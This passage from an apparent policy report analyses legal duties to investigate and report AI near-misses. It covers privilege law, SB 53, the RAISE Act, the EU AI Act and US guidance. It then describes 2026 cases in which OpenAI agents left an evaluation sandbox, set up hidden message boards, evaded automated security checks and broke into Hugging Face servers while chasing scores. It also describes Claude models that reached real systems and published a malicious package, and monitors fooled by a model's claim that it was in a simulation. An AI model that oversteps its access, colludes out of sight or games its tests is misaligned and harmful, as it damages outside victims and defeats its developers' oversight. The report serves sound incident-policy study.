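The best-established protection is attorney-client privilege. It covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those between employees and the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, as Reed Smith's *Privilege and the Post-Incident Investigation* explains. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither makes the underlying facts secret, so a plaintiff can still ask when a gauge failed, even if the engineer who discovered the failure told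 only a lawyer.

Most investigations after an incident have both a legal and a business purpose, and Reed Smith notes that federal courts disagree about how to treat such investigations. In October 2025, an appeals court sided with the energy company FirstEnergy, which had begun two internal investigations after it was implicated in a bribery scheme. The court rejected a lower court's reasoning for making the company hand over material from those investigations, according to Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Protects Internal Investigation Materials from Disclosure in Civil Suit* (2025). A routine near-miss report is probably harder to protect, because a firm would write it to fix its equipment and satisfy a regulator even if it didn't want legal advice.

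Some firms have asked courts to recognise a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect candid internal reviews even when no lawyer took part. The US Supreme Court had never ruled on it when Snell & Wilmer (2014) reviewed the cases. Some judges had limited it to material prepared for compulsory government reports. Under that test, a firm might get more protection for a report it had to file with a regulator than for a similar record it had to keep internally.

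Most firms deciding what to write about a near-miss cannot count on a judge to apply either version of the privilege. In *Lund v. City of Rockford et al* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called the privilege "moribund" and hoped to put it to rest for police internal investigations in Illinois. Courts also refused to apply it in environmental cases in 2011 and 2022, according to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*. A shipowner did better in *Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), where a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts limited questions about the owner's review of a collision but acknowledged that the privilege was not clearly established.

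Congress gave healthcare a clearer rule in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an event to a patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals and advises them on prevention. The Act makes that analysis privileged and confidential, but does not protect the patient's medical record or information the hospital keeps separately. *Is Your Root Cause Analysis Protected from Discovery?* (Paradies, 2026) reports that a Kentucky court recently applied this distinction after a patient's fall, protecting the hospital's root cause analysis but treating the incident report written at the time differently.

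The Act does not appear to have solved the problem of missing records. The health department published its detailed rules only in November 2008, so the October 2008 sample was too early to test the Act. Ten years later, hospitals were still missing about half of the harm. The Act also limits what the government can see. When HHS OIG counted events hospitals had reported to outside bodies, it had to leave out reports to patient safety organisations because the law protected them. A near-miss law that relies on inspectable records could not copy this protection in full, since the regulator must be able to read the analysis.

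### Records written for lawyers

Where privilege depends on a lawyer's involvement, firms have a reason to let the lawyer run the investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined how this affects investigations of cyberattacks, using interviews with company security teams, lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*). It found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, restricted who in the company could read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report.

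These steps may protect the company in court, but they can also keep its own engineers from learning how the attacker got in. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that lawyers frequently weaken the long-term security of their clients and society. Interviews cannot establish how many breaches this has caused, but they show a way of reducing q that also reduces b, because a report that could not help a plaintiff may also be unhelpful to an engineer.

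This gives the refinery a third option besides writing an honest record or none at all. Suppose it spends $10,000 on a one-page record that attributes the near-miss to operator error and recommends retraining. The page has a 1% chance of costing the refinery $4 million, and it leads to no useful repair. Its expected cost is $50,000, compared with $150,000 for the honest record after counting the value of the repair. If the law requires only that a record exist, the refinery will choose the single page however large the penalty for having no record.

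To achieve more than this, a law must either make honest records less risky or penalise empty ones. In the example, the expected penalty for an inadequate analysis would have to exceed $100,000. An inspector would need enough engineering knowledge to recognise such an analysis, and the FAA's experience with American Airlines suggests that this is difficult.

Firms can also keep the original evidence, the technical analysis and the lawyers' assessment in separate records, as Reed Smith advises, so that they can hand over facts without revealing legal advice. Reed Smith adds that lawyers must not remove unfavourable findings or discard drafts. An investigator who follows this advice can still write a useful report, but the technical analysis may end up in court.

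### How protection can hide wrongdoing

Strong protection would make honest records less risky for a firm to keep, but it could also shield a firm that knew about a danger and did nothing. Adams and Reese note that a privileged audit may contain the cause of a violation, the extent of the damage and the steps needed to correct it. Neither law enforcers nor people harmed by the violation can then see that information. The families of those killed at Texas City would have had good reason to want the 1994 report on the blowdown drum.

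Lawsuits also give firms a reason to fix faults. If the law removed the threat entirely, a firm might record every near-miss without fixing any of the faults that caused them. AI companies face the same tension. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Twenty-one US states had passed some form of environmental audit privilege by 2000, and some also offered immunity for harms that firms found and corrected. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution and government inspections across state industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both, apparently because they encouraged firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased both, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to weaker incentives to prevent pollution.

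States choose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Pollution is also more common and easier to measure than a near-miss at a chemical plant. Even so, the results support protection with conditions over either extreme. The law could bar plaintiffs from using a firm's root cause analysis only if the firm wrote it promptly, completed the corrective action and gave inspectors full access. It could withdraw the protection for deliberate concealment, much as aviation's programmes exclude falsified reports. A plaintiff would still get the gauge readings and maintenance history, and could hire an engineer to interpret them.

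## What do AI laws and official guidance require now?

Almost no AI law requires companies to keep a record of near-misses, so they have had little need to ask how far the law would protect an honest one. California, New York and the EU require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, which all three define mainly by the harm done. US federal agencies have asked companies to track near-misses as well, but only in voluntary guidance.

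General US law adds few reporting duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some leaks of personal data. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer who sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour involves no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

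### What California and New York count as an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows it closely. New York amended that act on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and place extra duties on "large frontier developers", which are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

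The two laws use the same four kinds of "critical safety incident", which New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
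- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

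Only the deception clause covers events that hurt nobody. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet injured anyone with them, the theft is not a critical safety incident. The deception clause selects events by the harm they could cause, as the evidence from US mines suggests a near-miss law should. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it doesn't cover an agent that openly ignores its limits. The visa applications filed by Anthropic's model would probably fall outside it, because submitting a form on the wrong website does not deceive the developer or increase the risk of a catastrophe.

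New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader rule in 2025. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, an escape of model weights or a critical failure of controls if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it hurt no one. This was close to compulsory near-miss reporting, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with California's definition.

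### What developers must send and keep

California developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying a formal decision doesn't extend the deadline. Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

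These deadlines start running later than OSHA's 48-hour limit for chemical firms, which runs from the incident. If an agent misbehaves in July and its developer notices in September, the developer can still report on time. This avoids the problem Monsanto complained about, that a firm might be late before it recognised the danger. But the deadlines also don't penalise a developer whose poor monitoring means it finds out late or not at all.

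The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to give causes or corrective actions, so a developer can comply without investigating why its controls failed.

Both states also require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Developers often use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and outsiders may not see mistakes that happen there. If an agent had repeatedly tried to switch off its monitor, a candid developer might mention it in the summary. But the law requires summaries of assessments, not a list of events, so the developer decides whether a near-miss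 is important enough to include.

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The exemption lowers q, the chance that someone uses a record against the firm, but it does not stop the state from doing so. In New York, the office that receives these documents must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. Neither state's reporting section offers a safe harbour to a developer that reports honestly.

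Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they handle risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can seek $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. This makes the frameworks stronger than the toxic chemical plans in Massachusetts, which firms don't have to follow.

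A developer that promises in its framework to investigate every near-miss would therefore be legally required to do so. But a developer could leave near-misses out of its framework, since the law requires a procedure only for critical safety incidents. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving them out, because each added promise creates another way to break the law.

State laws include few rules about records. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the redacted text for five years. The reporting sections do not require developers to log unusual events or keep transcripts of their agents' actions, and they do not let the office that receives the reports inspect developers' files. An attorney general can demand documents under general law, as Alabama's did when he subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but that usually happens after something has gone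 wrong publicly.

California also requires large frontier developers to let employees who assess or manage critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The developer must update the person who reported the danger each month on its investigation and response. An employee's report of a near-miss could therefore prompt an internal investigation, but only if the danger is specific and substantial and arises from a catastrophic risk.

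New York may eventually supervise developers more actively. Its new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services and will charge large frontier developers for its running costs, so it should be easier to staff than OSHA's inspection programme. The Act also has a section on rulemaking, and regulations could add detail to the reporting duty. The office must publish anonymised findings each year from 2028, and California's office must do so from 2027. Other developers could learn from these findings, but the first ones may contain little because there are so few events to report.

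### The EU's separate rules for models and products

The EU's AI Act has one set of incident rules for powerful general-purpose models and another for products in sensitive uses. Both rely on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). This is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes the law:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
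- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event that could have led to one of these, but did not, falls outside the definition.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a reporting template and stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

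The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadline for a first report by type of event: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

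Commitment 9 also requires a root cause analysis. The developer must describe the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the incident, the factors behind those outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must keep this documentation for at least five years. The Code requires more on root causes than OSHA's paragraph (m) does.

The Code makes limited mention of near-misses. A report on a serious incident should include any related patterns the developer has found in its monitoring, such as data on near-misses. Under a similar rule, BP would have had to list the earlier vapour clouds at Texas City after the explosion that killed 15 people. The list would have helped investigators, but it would have come too late to prevent the explosion.

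Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code, if that information is not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By the end of that month it had sent information requests to more than 30 providers, focusing first on systemic risk, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Such a request could cover any near-miss files a developer keeps.

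The rules for products go further in one respect. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk when companies use them in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to national authorities, then promptly investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

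The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of these reports, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns early. But under the definition of a serious incident, the warning comes only after somebody has suffered harm.

Two other articles partly fill that gap. Under Article 26(5), as Agent Liability EU notes, a deployer must tell the provider if it has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Neither duty depends on actual harm. For example, if software that sorts emergency patients puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue and a nurse notices in time, the hospital may have to tell the provider, and the provider may have to investigate. High-risk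 systems must also record events automatically. Providers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can request them.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to a binding near-miss duty. It depends on the provider deciding that the event revealed a risk in the system, and it doesn't require the provider to log events it dismissed. It also covers products in listed uses, so it would rarely apply to a new model still in testing. Its start date is uncertain because the European Commission first gave August 2026 for Article 73, but in November 2025 proposed postponing the Act's main high-risk requirements.

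### What the US government has asked for

The federal guidance of October 2026 gives more weight to near-misses than any of these laws. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for developers whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision, though they say it may also be useful to deployers.

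A control incident under this guidance does not have to harm anyone, as the visa filings illustrate, but the agent must have acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause, so the event is not a control incident. It may still be a cybersecurity incident. Control incidents also do not have to involve hacking. The guidance gives unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and misuse of physical equipment as other examples.

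A control near-miss stops short of that. For example, an agent might find a password for another company's server and try to log in, but be blocked by a network filter. Nobody outside the developer would notice, and under the state laws the developer would generally have nothing to report. The guidance asks developers to decide in advance what counts as a near-miss, score its severity and build a way to stop the agent quickly if one occurs. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company must devise its own scale.

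As Hoefer describes, the guidance calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, carry out a root cause analysis and write an after-action report. It also calls for them to strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. Tamper resistance matters more here than at a refinery because an agent with enough access to a computer, unlike a pressure gauge, could delete the record of what it did there. The guidance also advises developers to work with independent auditors.

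A company that followed all of this guidance would have better near-miss records than OSHA requires of a chemical plant. The guidance also includes notifying the government and creates channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. The NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" companies to adopt the practices, but no one can fine a company for ignoring them, and the guidance gives inspectors no right to see the logs.

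After telling developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer. The process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Members of Congress have also introduced a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

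California and New York can give federal guidance legal force without waiting for Congress. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident reporting rules, if the document's reporting standards are at least as strict. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal document, failing to do so violates state law. If Michael's process covers near-misses and a state designates it, some developers could have an enforceable duty to report them. But a developer would have to choose the federal process over the narrower state rule, and it would have little reason to do so.

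### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was the first prominent test of these rules, and it showed how much they leave to interpretation.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, so only the clause on deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring could plausibly apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an outside assessment found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which could count as such deception.

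The officials' conclusion is still easy to defend. Getting past an automated check is not clearly deception, and a break-in at one company does not necessarily show a higher risk of killing 50 people. New York will use the same definition from January, so it would probably reach the same result. If a breach of this size can fall below the threshold, an attempt that a firewall blocked just before the agent reached Hugging Face almost certainly would too.

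OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Article 55 applies to models that a developer has placed on the market, but OpenAI said that the primary driver of the breach was an internal research model it had never released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, which 虎嗅网 calls a structural loophole.

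On that reading, the Article 55 duty could apply to a breach if a released model took part, but not if an unreleased model carried out the same breach alone. That would be odd, since the damage to the victim would be identical and the unreleased model might be more dangerous. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether even this breach required a report.

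Andrš (2026) takes the opposing view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not qualify for the exemption. A model that exists only in a security evaluation is harder to bring within the Act, although victims of a break-in by the model could argue that it affects their rights.

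Lawyers could also dispute whether the harm was serious enough. Article 3(49) requires serious harm to property or one of the other listed outcomes, and copying private code may not qualify. The Code of Practice makes this argument harder for OpenAI to make, because it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The same uncertainty arose over a second incident, known as RubyGems. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have had a sound legal reason to treat the two events differently, but the AI Office was left to pursue the second one informally.

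*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its rules already give regulators the tools they need, while legal experts question how far those powers extend. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until the Commission or a court settles the scope of Article 55, a developer has a reasonable argument for staying silent about an unreleased model.

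### Who must investigate a near-miss?

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Do near-misses count? | Internal investigation | Records | Outside access | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only some deception by a model | No general duty | Redacted text, five years | State receives reports and internal-use summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
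| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Only some deception by a model | No general duty | Redacted text, five years | State receives reports and internal-use summaries | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident | Only as background to a serious incident | Root cause analysis, under the Code | Five years, under the Code | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | 2 to 15 days, under the Code |
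| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident, or a known risk | If they reveal a risk in the system | Yes | Automatic logs, at least six months | National authorities can request logs and documents | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents |
| US federal practices | Control incident or near-miss | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | Evidence and tamper-resistant logs, but voluntary | Whatever the company shares | None that is binding |

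None of these regimes requires a frontier developer to investigate its near-misses in general and keep records of them that can be inspected. The EU's high-risk rules come closest, but they cover only particular products and may not yet apply in practice. The Commission has the inspection powers a near-miss law would need, and the US agencies have described the necessary records, but no government has yet combined the two.

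F in the earlier inequality is usually zero, so an honest record depends on whether the developer thinks the repair is worth the cost and the legal risk. Some developers will think so, because they want their models to work and their engineers want to know what went wrong. A developer that decides otherwise breaks no general rule, and if the Commission later asks for its near-miss files under Article 91, the developer can truthfully answer that it has none.

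## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about internal investigation?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times in the six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. No law clearly required the company to investigate these signs, so the case gives a rough idea of what such a duty could have changed. Anthropic's incidents that year raise another problem, because the company found several of them only when it searched its records weeks or months later.

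### How the models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the case with help from another research group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

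The agents found ways to leave each other messages on the shared service and to reach the internet through it. They then came across login credentials of Hugging Face users that were already public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored their answers. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

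Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, and said so publicly a day later.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's August technical report traces the message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. The team may not have seen this, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the later attack.

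The second warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and crashed it. The next day, responders found that agents had created an unauthorised account and gained administrator control, and OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker, JFrog, about a flaw the agents had discovered. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on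 the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rebuild happened to erase the board, but because the leaders did not know about it, they had no reason to check whether agents could start another. Yet the team that saw the activity in May and the responders in June both knew something about the board.

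### What an investigation duty would have changed

A duty like the one in OSHA's process safety rule would have required OpenAI to start an investigation within 48 hours of each event, write a report and record how it resolved the findings. The table compares this with two reporting duties. One covers serious harm, as the state laws mostly do, and the other covers control incidents as US agencies defined them in October, with New York's 72-hour deadline. The table assumes that the internal team saw the first warning on 26 May.

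| Warning | Latest start for an investigation | Report of serious harm | Report of a control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 28 May | Probably not required | Due 29 May |
| 27 June | 29 June | Probably not required | Due 30 June |
| 5 July | 7 July | Probably not required | Due 8 July |

An investigation in May would have had the best chance of preventing the July attack. OpenAI later traced the first misuse of the shared service to tasks that agents could not complete because they lacked access to the files they needed. Tasks that agents could not complete also drove the July attack. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A root cause analysis in May could have led OpenAI to remove impossible tasks from its training runs or to give agents an acceptable way to give up.

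The timing also mattered because closing the message board in May might have changed the research model behind most of the attack, whereas by July an investigation could only have contained it. The model was one of several that OpenAI began training in May and June. Severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to it, and OpenAI thinks training may also have reinforced the model's habit of probing its surroundings for ways to cheat.

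Hindsight is also most misleading about what happened in May. The team had seen an agent break the rules of a training exercise, and models look for shortcuts all the time. A reasonable engineer could have concluded that nothing serious was likely to follow, in which case a duty worded like OSHA's would not have applied. The agencies' definition of a control incident would have covered the event more clearly, because it does not depend on predicting harm. We also can't tell how many equally strange events staff saw that spring that came to nothing, since a report on the Hugging Face attack would not be expected to list them.

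On 27 June, OpenAI's responders investigated and correctly identified what the agents were doing. A legal duty to investigate would also have required a written report explaining why the run could continue. An investigator who checked the service's accounts would probably have noticed the administrator accounts that agents had created the day before. OpenAI might then have shut the service down about a week earlier, and the leaders who dealt with it would have known about the message board. The attack might still have happened if they had made much the same repairs and restarted the tests.

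A 48-hour rule alone would have changed nothing in the July outage, because OpenAI began investigating well within that time. It took the service offline the same day and fixed what it had found, but the agents were back online about a day after the tests resumed. The investigation should have looked for earlier related events, which BP's investigators also failed to do at Texas City. Someone also needed the authority to keep the tests stopped until OpenAI understood why agents kept leaving their sandboxes.

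OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It is writing a protocol that defines which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can pause the work. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff do not respond quickly to an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. However, this is an easy test for the system, because OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying the same incident.

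### What a report to a regulator would have changed

A duty to report serious harm would probably have led to no report before the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the attack. Under a duty to report control incidents, a regulator would have learned of the May sighting six weeks earlier. But the first report might have included only the fact that an agent in training had reached the internet, and an official could easily have filed it away with dozens of others.

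The second report would have been more useful, because an official who read both could have seen that agents were using the same service to communicate a month after staff first noticed it. OpenAI's leaders did not know this on 5 July. A regulator that keeps a firm's reports together can sometimes connect events that the firm's teams see separately. In this case, though, the regulator would have had to ask the right question within about ten days. The third report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack, when agents were already back online.

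Reports could also have helped people outside OpenAI. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes that incidents with other companies' agents have also involved such boards. A regulator with reports from several developers might have identified a general problem before July. If OpenAI had investigated thoroughly in May and found its agents using Hugging Face users' credentials, it could also have warned Hugging Face directly. Revoking those credentials would not have been enough, because the agents used different ones in July, but Hugging Face would have known what kind of attack to expect.

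### Getting used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights. The shuttle had come back safely each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On Vaughan's account, this required no cover-up or deliberate rule-breaking.

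AI developers are exposed to the same process because they see models misbehave every day. Models often find an unintended way to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes most cases as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. An agent that gets around a block on internet access can look like it is taking a slightly more inventive shortcut. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents, in the safety documents it publishes with each model.

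The evidence that this happened at OpenAI is only suggestive. The advice on 27 June fits the pattern, because staff understood that agents were misusing the service and still let them continue. But they may have had a sound reason at the time, such as confidence in the other barriers around the test. A simpler explanation for the July outage is that the people in charge never received the information.

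The remedy depends on the cause. If information is not being passed on, a shared log that every responder has to check would solve much of the problem. It would help less if staff have come to see such events as normal, because they may not log them at all. Similarly, hospital staff did not report much of the harm to their patients because they did not think it counted. To find unlogged events, someone outside the team would have to sample the transcripts and ask why particular events are missing from the log.

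### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The company writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began the review "in response to this incident". By 24 July, after going through 141,006 test runs, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

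The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, left the connection open. In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could contact by the end of July had noticed anything.

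A duty to investigate internally would not have started any investigation here, because neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached knew that anything had happened. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look and an idea of what to look for. The disclosure reached a direct competitor and produced results within three days, whereas United's internal warning in 1974 never reached TWA. If OpenAI had published its findings in May, Anthropic might have checked its tests two months sooner, although that would still have been too late to prevent the April incident.

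This is good evidence for sharing between firms, but it supports public disclosure of a serious attack more than it supports routine reporting. A confidential report of a near-miss would have helped Anthropic only if the regulator had passed on the lesson. Anthropic also chose to search, and a less cautious company could have read the same announcement and decided that its sandboxes were fine.

Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

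Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search directly and the second only indirectly, through the gap found in August.

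The four incidents involved seven runs, or roughly one in every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them all. Any law that expects AI companies to find their own near-misses will therefore depend on automated searches, which can also miss incidents. Anthropic found in tests that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious package, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in tests.

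Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had been reckless. Researchers re-ran the malicious package case from several points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

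An inspector who read only the July report would have learned of a configuration error and a plan to prevent another. The September analysis pointed to a problem in the models themselves, which better sandboxes would contain but not fix. Even then, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in how it had trained them. Investigators of a tank overflow can take the gauge apart, but a model's training rarely has one faulty part to find, so early conclusions about AI incidents should probably be provisional.

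Anthropic's searches also turned up some near-misses in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found faults in how staff had set up sandboxes for recent internal tests. Models had used these faults but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

### A false tip to the police

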